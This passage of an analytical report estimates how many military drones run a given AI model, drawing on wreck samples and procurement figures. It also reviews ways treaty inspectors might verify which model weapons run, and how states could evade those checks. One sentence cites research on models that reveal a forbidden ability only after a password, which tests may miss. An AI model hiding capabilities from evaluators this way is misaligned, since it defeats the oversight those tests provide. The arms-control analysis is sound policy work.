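All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for the first two factors. Buyers who work for the army have the strongest reason to keep a shipment out of the records. If A has underestimated B's imports, the missing modules probably went into weapons more often than the recorded ones did, so A has underestimated both factors. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors (0 means unrelated and 1 means moving in step), the range widens to 170 to 6,200. If the errors in all four original ranges moved in step, the 90% interval would be 10 to 28,800, the same range A got by multiplying the extremes.

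A also has to repeat the calculation for every type of computer that can run M and add up the results. An estimate from Nvidia Jetson records alone would be too low if B also uses Rockchip boards. CSIS went through Ukraine's database of recovered parts in January 2026 and found that 465 processors from Russian drones could in theory support AI. It matched several Nvidia modules to drones already known to use AI, but it warns that finding such a part in a drone doesn't prove that the drone was autonomous.

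Modules can also outlast the drone they came in. CSIS describes a reconnaissance version of Russia's V2U that lands by parachute, and B could move the computer from such a drone into an attack drone. A estimates the remaining stock by subtracting launches from the number of modules installed, so it would count these reused modules as lost. Suppose B has put 10,000 modules into drones and A counts 9,000 launches, leaving 1,000. If 1,000 of the launched drones came back, B really has 2,000 modules left. A has overcounted losses by only an eighth, but its estimate of the stock is half the true figure.

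A could lose most of the precision it gained from the 30 wrecks if they are a biased sample. If A were five times as likely to recover one kind of drone as the other, and didn't know which kind it was more likely to recover, 12 wrecks out of 30 would fit any true share from about 12% to 77%. That range is nearly as wide as the 5% to 80% A started with.

Old wrecks can mislead A as well. CSIS reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no external communications. The mix of drone types changes too. Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* reports that Russia has stopped making the jet-powered Geran-3 and now builds newer jet models. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian air force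 spokesman as saying that, by August 2026, up to two-thirds of the drones in some Russian strikes were jet-powered. If B's forces change this quickly, A should give recent wrecks more weight, which leaves it with a smaller sample.

Without M's share, the formula gives the number of fielded drones that have a suitable module, whatever the module currently runs. In the example, that is about 600 to 12,000, with a middle value of 2,700. B could change the number running M to anything from zero to that total with an overnight software update, and A could not detect this from the 30 wrecks, because B launched those drones before the update.

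### Upper limits, best guesses and proof of presence

A could use the same evidence to support claims of very different strength. A could set an upper limit from the hardware count alone, without reading any files. If B has no more than 120,000 modules, it can't have more than 120,000 drones with M on that type of module, and B could not get round this limit with an update. But the limit is 25 times the top of the combined estimate. It is also uncertain, because 120,000 was the top of a 90% interval, and it does not cover drones with M on other chips.

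The best single estimate depends on how it will be used. The median is about 1,030 drones, so the true number is equally likely to be higher or lower. The average is about 1,600 because a few of the possibilities involve very large numbers. An official who has to buy air defences might reasonably plan for 4,800.

One good wreck is enough to prove that M is present. The 12 wrecks with M show that B fielded at least 12 such drones, but not that B has any left, because all 12 are in A's laboratory. Finding M in none of the 30 wrecks would be weaker evidence, because up to about 10% of B's 12,000 drones, or more than 1,000, could still run it (with 95% confidence).

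### Ukraine's guidance modules

Published contracts offer a partly independent check, and sometimes they make several of the factors unnecessary. If a buyer orders 50,000 drones with a named guidance system already installed, an analyst does not need to estimate the module count, the share put into weapons or the share with that system. But how much a contract reveals depends partly on how the AI is bought. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) explains that armed forces may acquire AI as part of a new platform, as an upgrade to an existing one, or as software for use across several systems. An order for new drones normally states a quantity, while a software licence may not mention weapons.

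The best public figures are for Auterion, which makes drone software and the computers that run it. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Auterion agreed to supply the modules by the end of 2025 under a Pentagon contract. In July 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering another 50,000 Shrike drones with Auterion's Skynode S system (Rozouvan, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, 2026). The German government is paying for the drones.

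Suppose Ukraine has received all 33,000 modules and 20,000 of the Shrikes, and that between 10% and 50% of these 53,000 remain unused. The deliveries and the shares are invented. Ukraine would then have between 5,300 and 26,500 drones with Auterion's guidance. The top of that range is five times the bottom, which makes it much narrower than A's, where the top is 22 times the bottom.

Even so, this would be a count of one company's product rather than one model, because the modules may run different versions of the software. An operator picks the target for a Shrike, and the drone then locks on and flies itself into the target. Whether the Shrike belongs in a count of autonomous weapons depends on whether its software could also pick a target. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", so the same question probably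 applies to many of the guided drones in Ukrainian statistics.

Counting drones by type would work badly in Ukraine, because one supplier's technology can appear in many types. Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (1 December 2026) reported that more than 200 drone manufacturers use the two companies' technology. Some manufacturers may buy only cameras. For the others, the supplier's sales ledger would be far more useful than airframe numbers from each manufacturer.

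### What the figures for Russia, the United States and China measure

Russia's drone production totals are large, but they don't help estimate what share of the drones carry AI. Ukranews' *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Russia plans to make 7.3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026, which a pilot normally steers through the drone's camera. If 1% of them carried a module that could run M, there would be 73,000 such drones, and if 0.1% did, there would be 7,300.

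The Molniya, the cheap attack drone that Russia tested over Zaporizhzhia, allows a closer estimate. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version includes some basic AI, so the share of Molniya-2s with some AI is close to 100%. It also reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. But the standard homing system only follows a high-contrast moving object after an operator has locked on to it, and doesn't recognise what the object is. The versions that choose their own targets use a more capable system, and there are no public figures for how many Molniya-2s have each system.

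Figures exist for both orders and launches of Shahed-type drones, but subtracting one from the other does not reliably show how much the stockpile is growing. Ukrinform's *Russia increases its defense procurement for various types of Shahed drones* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian military intelligence official who puts Russia's order for 2026 at more than 100,000, up from about 12,000 in 2024. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that Russia launched about 5,340 a month in the second half of 2025, or 64,000 a year at that rate. The difference is 36,000, but the two figures cover different years, the drones ordered may not all be delivered, and the order includes the Gerbera, a cheaper drone that often serves as a decoy. The institute also found that a growing share of the drones carry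 cameras and radio modems, which may mean more control by human pilots.

The United States publishes much more, and its figures show that the number of weapons announced can far exceed the number fielded. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) says the department has ordered 30,000 small attack drones. But Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that, as of 25 August, the programme's own tracker showed only 22,320 ordered. Manufacturers had delivered 13,440 of them, and all the drones from three companies were still awaiting inspection. In June, the military had accepted just 1,040 of the 2,400 drones the leading supplier had shipped, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Only accepted drones come close to meeting the definition of fielded, and some of those may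 still be in a depot.

Roblin blames the delays on a shortage of parts that meet American rules against Chinese components, including computer chips. For a few months, the supply of these parts limited the number of drones, so someone tracking the parts could have put a useful upper limit on that number. Russia and Ukraine avoid the shortage by buying Chinese parts, and B could do the same.

Plans are even less reliable. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* described funding for about 340,000 drones over two years. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the target is now more than 200,000 by 2027, and that the leading companies in a second competition will supply the next 60,000. The War Department calls the 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled" but does not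 name a model. Nineteen companies entered 23 designs in the second competition, so the drones probably won't all run the same model.

China doesn't appear to publish comparable figures for orders or deliveries, and its known military notices about DeepSeek and Qwen are not for weapons.

### The closest published estimate

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many weapons in service run one particular model. Governments publish results of drone strikes, but these are hard to convert into numbers of drones. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, covers strikes since the start of 2026. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. A million hits would take 6.7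 million drones at a 15% success rate, but only 1.3 million at 75%. To choose a rate, an analyst would already have to know how many of the drones used AI. Some drones also drop bombs and return, so one drone can hit several targets.

A report about the Hornet, an attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, allows a much more precise estimate. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed defence source who says that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets within three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance. The American manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, developed the guidance system in-house, and the system can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. So one company's AI was on board more than 10,000 weapons used in that period and probably guided more than 5,000 of them.

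Those drones are gone, so the figure does not show how many Ukraine has left. If deliveries and launches are roughly in balance, the remaining stock follows from a simple relation:

stock = launches per month × average months between delivery and launch

Ukraine launched about 3,300 Hornets a month. The stock is about 1,500 if each Hornet is held for two weeks before launch, and about 10,000 if each is held for three months. Neither Ukraine nor the manufacturer has said how long Hornets are held.

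## Could inspections or checks built into weapons verify which model they run?

If B agreed to inspections, A could examine the drones directly instead of estimating their number from purchases and wrecks. No treaty provides for this yet, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four approaches. B could prove that AI cannot control certain functions, such as firing; that the drone's computer is too weak for autonomous attacks; that the drone has loaded an approved model; or that B's forces used the drone within the rules.

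They judge the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons to be "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. Rules on computing in data centres could go from unverifiable to verifiable in the same period. Weapons are harder to verify partly because they move around and because an army has much to lose if an inspector learns how they work.

### Inspecting only what controls the attack

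A drone's software normally consists of separate subsystems for tasks such as navigation, communication and firing. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors read only the subsystems that matter to the treaty. B would open these "verification zones" to inspectors and keep everything else closed, including the operating system. Inspectors would assume that every closed part contains AI and trace where the firing subsystem gets its orders. If an order to fire can come from a closed part, they have to assume that AI could give it. The drone complies if such orders can come only from an open part that passes on a human's command.

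The simplest way to separate two parts is not to connect them. If they have to exchange data, a small program called a checkpoint would pass some messages and block others. It might accept target coordinates from closed navigation software but reject an order to fire. Mittelsteadt expects a checkpoint to be short enough for an inspector to understand, unlike a neural network.

This arrangement suits a drone that launches missiles, because it has a distinct firing circuit. A drone that explodes on impact attacks by steering into its target, so the verification zone would have to include the guidance software, which is probably what B most wants to hide. Mittelsteadt also concedes that the subsystems of many existing weapons are too interconnected to separate easily, and that redesigning them would take time. Redesign might be faster for cheap attack drones, because their makers already change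 the design often.

B could also comply by moving the AI off the drone. Harack and colleagues point out that a remote automated system could send the order to fire. The inspector would find that every order arrives by radio, but could not tell from the drone whether an officer or a copy of M in a data centre had sent it. The rule would still have some effect, since the drone would depend on a link that the enemy can jam.

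A would leave any drone that passed this inspection out of its count, because no model on board could complete an attack. A drone that failed might run M or some other model.

### Looking for AI chips

Inspectors would learn fewer secrets if they examined only the hardware, because looking at a chip doesn't reveal how it works. Mittelsteadt suggests first checking whether the weapon, or the part of it that fires, contains an AI chip. If it doesn't, and no other computer can connect to that part, AI is probably not in control.

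A drone that runs a detector may have no separate AI chip for inspectors to find, because manufacturers have built AI circuits into general-purpose processors such as the Rockchip RK3588. In 2021 this check had seemed likely to become easier. Mittelsteadt cited a McKinsey forecast that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be a specialised type that inspectors could recognise.

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a weapon cannot act autonomously. Mittelsteadt is more cautious about small drones, because an ordinary processor may be fast enough for them. That caution fits B's drones better, since a 3-million-parameter detector can process several images a second on the ordinary processor of a hobbyist computer board.

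Some drones are too weak to run even the small detector, and B could prove it by showing inspectors the processor, memory or power supply. Suppose a basic pilot-steered drone has only a flight controller that performs 500 million operations a second. The detector needs about 9 billion operations per image, so the controller would take 18 seconds to process each one, and the drone would pass its target long before it finished. Inspectors could exclude such drones from the count within minutes. But a technician could add a more powerful board almost as quickly, so the finding would hold only until someone changed the hardware.

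### When the software changes after the inspection

Suppose inspectors read the software of all 1,000 drones at a depot on Monday and find no copy of M. If B installs M on Tuesday, the inspectors' report no longer shows what the drones run. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. Altmann (2024) concludes in *Verification Is Possible* that confirming in advance that a drone can't attack autonomously is "virtually impossible", even if its owner lets inspectors read the whole control program.

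B may not have to install anything. Kallenborn notes that lethal autonomy might be "just a setting" on a weapon that a person otherwise operates. The chair of the Geneva talks said the definition depends on what a weapon is capable of. If so, such a weapon counts as autonomous whether the setting is on or off. Inspectors would still have to find the setting, and tests may not reveal it. Harack and colleagues describe models that show a forbidden ability only after someone enters a password, and warn that current tests might miss it.

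Mittelsteadt proposes that the checks continue after the inspectors leave. The inspectors would keep a hash of the approved software, and a device in the drone would regularly compute a new hash and transmit it. By comparing the two, A could detect a change in the software without seeing the code. But if B improved its software every two weeks, A would receive 26 alerts a year from each drone, and any of them might be for a harmless correction or the installation of M. B could submit every new version for approval first, but an army at war is unlikely to wait. The device also couldn't transmit while the drone was switched off in storage.

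A second proposal is to monitor Van Eck radiation, the faint radio emissions that unshielded electronics give off as they run a program. A sensor would be trained on the drone's normal patterns and would report unfamiliar ones. Mittelsteadt cites research in which this method detected added malware more than 99% of the time. But circuits' emissions change as they age, and power lines or jamming equipment could disturb the readings. If 1% of B's 10,000 drones caused a false alarm, inspectors would have to re-examine 100 of them.

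The method may be particularly weak at recognising models. A fine-tuned copy of M performs the same operations as the original on slightly different numbers, so their emissions may be almost identical. Harack and colleagues consider the idea very speculative for weapons.

### Having the drone prove which model it loaded

Attestation would let inspectors check which model a drone runs without reading its files. As the drone starts, a protected part of its chip would compute a hash of the model it loads. The inspector would send the chip a random number, as in the location checks on accelerators, and the chip would sign the number and the hash with its private key. The inspector would then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved model. The random number would prevent B from replaying an old answer.

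The signature covers only what that chip has loaded. If the drone contains a second computer, M could be running there, so inspectors would still need to look inside. They would also need the hash of every approved version, since each version has a different one.

B would worry that A could capture a drone and copy an unprotected model from it. Harack and colleagues outline a way to protect both sides. B would bring the drone to a facility that both states had checked. Inspectors would confirm that the model's fingerprint matched the approved one and watch technicians load the model. The drone would then encrypt the model with a key unique to its own hardware, and the inspectors would record the fingerprint of the encrypted version. They could later check that the encrypted version hadn't changed, without seeing the model itself.

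The key could come from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. Because every drone would have its own key, every encrypted copy of M would have a different fingerprint. A's list of fingerprints would therefore also identify individual drones, giving A something close to the count it wants. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware or facilities that could do all this. They think several years of focused work might produce them, but they are very unsure whether the design is feasible.

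Chip licensing would also prevent a chip from running a model without a signed licence that names both the chip and the approved model. If each licence expired after a month, the number of valid licences would give A an upper limit on the number of working drones with M, and destroyed drones would drop out of the total within a month.

The two sides would have to agree on who issues the licences. If A did, it could ground B's drones by refusing to renew their licences. If B did, A would need proof that it had seen every licence. They could divide the signing key among several parties. But if all of them had to sign, any one party could block new licences, and so could an attack on the site where one party kept its part of the key. Harack and colleagues note that reliable licensing systems for chips are not yet available.

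The strictest proposal would bind one model to one device, so that nobody could copy the model to other hardware and the device could never run a different model. This would remove the software update problem, because updates would be impossible. But if A repainted its tanks and M stopped recognising them, B would have to replace the computers in all 3,000 drones. Harack and colleagues regard the loss of updates as a major political and technical obstacle, and the hardware as highly speculative.

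B's existing drones have none of these features, and neither do the cheap boards it could use to run M instead. So a treaty would have to forbid weapons without an approved chip, and inspectors would have to search for any that B had not declared.

### Checking an attack afterwards

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) accepted that nobody could prove that software had no autonomous option. They proposed checking attacks afterward. Remotely operated weapons would remain legal, but a human would have to select every target and order every attack.

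When an operator gave the order, the control station would save the video the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. B would keep this record. A "glass box", with hardware and software open to inspection, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the order. It would send both to a second glass box on the weapon, which would log when the weapon fired. If the order came before the shot and the hash on the weapon matched the record, the control station and the weapon were in contact at the time.

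An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections. If it later doubted that a human had controlled an attack, it could ask B for the full record and check it against the hash. B couldn't alter the record without causing a mismatch, and a spy couldn't learn anything about the attack from the hashes alone.

Altmann adds that a present-day drone which destroys itself would send its data to the control station just before the attack. The organisation could investigate attacks chosen at random or ones that seemed suspicious, probably no more than about a year later, once the information had lost its military value. Altmann sees political will as the main problem and thinks the extra equipment would cost very little, because armies already record remote-controlled attacks.

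Observers could help decide which attacks to investigate by looking for signs of autonomy. One sign is a weapon reacting faster than any human could. Kallenborn suggests that another is hundreds of drones adapting together to events. A large number of drones is weak evidence on its own, since they may be following preprogrammed routes.

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers, was more doubtful. Its *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019) set out challenges and possible solutions for policymakers but did not propose a verification scheme. Harack and colleagues cite it for concerns about keeping records of attacks and for the technical and operational difficulty of demonstrating human control. For instance, a video of a hand pressing a button doesn't show whether the operator judged the target or just approved whatever M suggested. Gubrud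 and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge without relying on the machine's assessment, but a recording can show only what was on the screen.

Harack and colleagues add that storing everything on board may be impractical for weapons that operate for months. If the army stores the data centrally instead, inspectors have to trust that it came from the weapon. A hash can prove that a record hasn't changed since it was sealed, but not that the record was genuine.

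These records would help A with its count only indirectly, because they would show who ordered an attack, not which model was on the drone. Gubrud and Altmann would also require states to register every remotely operated weapon, so A would at least learn how many B had declared. Harack and colleagues suggest combining the hashes from many weapons to conceal the size of the fleet. This might make the scheme more acceptable to B, but it would hide the number A is trying to find.

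### What else the inspectors would learn

An inspector who can confirm that a drone runs M may also learn how to defeat the drone. Harack and colleagues argue that an enemy could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures. Even a test that gives only yes-or-no answers can reveal too much. If A is allowed to submit pictures to M, A could include tanks with several camouflage patterns and find out which pattern M overlooks. B would therefore want to examine A's tests first, while A would want to keep them secret so that B couldn't prepare M to pass them.

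The location of the drones is sensitive too. Inspectors would need to know which depots hold the drones to count them, and A could later use that information to choose targets. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers could use what they learned about his security apparatus against him. B might refuse access for a similar reason even if it were complying, so A couldn't treat a refusal as proof of cheating.

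States have found ways to limit what inspectors see. Under New START, Russia and the United States could cover the warheads on a missile, and inspectors counted the covered objects. For software, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides monitor. It could compare a file from a drone with M and report only whether they matched. Someone would still have to bring the right file from the right drone, and both sides would have to trust the centre with some of their most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues say that building one would require solving security problems that have no publicly known solutions.

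The conflict is less severe if A has already recovered M from a wreck, because B then loses less by confirming which model its drones run. But B may not know what A has managed to read, and A has good reason not to tell B.

### How earlier treaties counted weapons

States have successfully counted large numbers of weapons before.

| Treaty | Limit | How inspectors identified the weapons |
|---|---|---|
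| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), in force 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km; the two sides destroyed 2,692 | Size, X-ray images and radiation measurements |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990 | 20,000 tanks and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles for each bloc, as well as artillery, aircraft and helicopters | Photographs, weight and gun calibre |
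| New START, in force 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | A unique identifier on each missile and bomber, and warhead counts on selected missiles |

The CFE limits show that inspectors could count 10,000 drones. But the treaty defined a tank partly by its weight (at least 16.5 tonnes) and the calibre of its gun (at least 75 millimetres), which inspectors could check from outside. Altmann recommends exchanging similar data on uncrewed weapons, including their size. This would help inspectors recognise a type of drone, but two drones of the same type may run different models.

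INF inspectors faced a problem closer to A's. The Soviet Union could keep its SS-25 missile, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore stayed permanently outside the factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray large containers leaving the site. At missile bases, inspectors could measure radiation through a missile's container to distinguish the three warheads of an SS-20 from the single warhead of an SS-25. These instruments worked because the missiles differed physically, whereas an X-ray of a drone would show its computer but not the model stored on it.

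Permanent inspectors could still count drones as they left a factory. A factory making 5,000 drones a month would produce about 167 a day, and registering them at two minutes each would take less than six hours. That is manageable at one factory, but far harder in a country with hundreds of drone makers, some of them small workshops.

Identifiers like those used under New START could make each inspection more useful. Suppose a treaty allows B 3,000 drones with M and requires a tamper-resistant tag on each. A single untagged drone with M would be a violation wherever A found it, so even a wreck would count as evidence. But B may use up thousands of drones a month, whereas missiles stay in service for decades. B would have to report each loss, and A could rarely check whether a drone had exploded or was still in storage.

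Inspectors can test a random sample of declared drones instead of every one. Suppose B says that none of the 10,000 drones in its depots runs M, but 500 do. If inspectors test 60 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that runs M. They won't find any of the 500 if B keeps them in a warehouse it hasn't declared, however many declared drones they test.

Hidden stocks are a problem for every arms treaty. Before signing the CFE treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, beyond the area the limits covered. Western governments noticed because tanks travel by rail and are kept in large open lots. Drones would be harder to spot, because in crates they look like any other freight.

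In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), Gubrud and Altmann reply that routine inspections and national intelligence should reveal any activity large enough to threaten a state strategically. Their 2013 paper argues that powerful autonomous weapons would also need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal. Ukraine discovered Russia's trials over Zaporizhzhia within months, which supports the point about testing. But the trials didn't reveal how many such drones Russia had, and B could test M on 50 drones before copying it to thousands.

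### Counting every capable drone

One way to avoid the software update problem is to count every drone that could run M, regardless of its installed software. START I, the 1991 predecessor of New START, similarly counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, however many were on board, so inspectors didn't have to look inside every missile.

Suppose 8,000 of B's 10,000 drones have a camera and a computer fast enough for M. All 8,000 would count, even if only 3,000 run M today, and B couldn't change that total with a software update. The rule would give A a firm limit on how many declared drones could run M tomorrow, which matters more for A's defences than the number that run it today.

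The treaty would have to define how fast a computer must be to count. As with export controls, a threshold low enough to cover every possible detector would probably cover too much, including drones that use a small processor only to transmit video. Inspectors would also have to either treat an empty connector as harmless or count every drone to which someone could add a board.

Altmann thinks the best option for verification is a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts instead of computers. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann accepts that they won't give them up soon. These visible signs are also less reliable for small drones, since soldiers can strap explosives to a civilian drone. Kallenborn argues that checks on production suit nuclear weapons better than autonomous ones, because a simple autonomous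 weapon requires only basic programming skills. Hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

Ukraine and Russia would probably be among the first to object to a capability rule. Both use large numbers of drones that lock on to a target after a pilot has chosen it, and many of these would count as autonomous weapons because of their computers. Countries that export armed drones would have similar reasons to object. Supporters of human control might object too, because if a piloted drone uses up as much of a state's allowance as an autonomous one, the state gains nothing under the treaty by keeping the pilot.

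Exceptions could reduce the resistance, but they would bring back the original problem. Under New START, the United States altered some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted toward its limits. Russia complained that it couldn't confirm the changes were permanent. B might claim to have disabled autonomous attack on 5,000 drones, and a software lock would be much easier to reverse than a physical change to a bomber.

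### Tests in purchase contracts

A state that buys weapons can demand access that it would never grant a rival. Goussac and Boulanin recommend using this power to enforce commitments on military AI. Before inviting bids, armed forces would turn broad principles into testable requirements, such as maximum error rates. The contract would specify what the supplier must prove, and the buyer would keep enough in-house expertise to check the supplier's claims. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that this is hard when the buyer lacks technical staff or the supplier treats its software as a trade secret.

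George Gor and Kofi Yeboah propose something similar for Africa in a policy brief, which The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises. Suppliers would have to declare a weapon's autonomous functions and limits on targeting, provide test evidence, and report incidents and significant changes. Contracts would require checks on delivery and after every update, and the buyer could suspend or cancel the purchase if a claim proved false. The checks after updates could catch changes that a single inspection would miss, but they depend on the supplier reporting each update or the buyer noticing it.

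African states could share the cost through regional assessors with controlled access to sensitive systems. The Future Society's brief cites the African Commission on Nuclear Energy as a precedent for pooling expertise. It also cites a 2025 study which found that nineteen African countries and the African Union had obtained 167 drone systems from 2000 to 2024, all with some autonomous functions. The brief cautions that this is not a definitive count of AI-enabled weapons, so better declarations from suppliers would be useful even before anyone tested a model.

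These tests would mainly protect the buyer. If B bought drones with M from a foreign company, its defence ministry could require a list of serial numbers and the software version on each drone. That list would contain most of what A wants to know, but B would have no duty to share it. If B developed M itself, the same government would write the requirements, run the tests and decide whether to publish the results. In a 2019 statement, iPRAW concluded that national weapon reviews alone were not enough to address the problems of autonomous weapons.

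A treaty could require B to give its purchase and test records to an international organisation, which could compare them with a sample of drones. The organisation would then know how many drones B had accepted with M installed, but it would need reports of later updates and losses to work out how many still run M.
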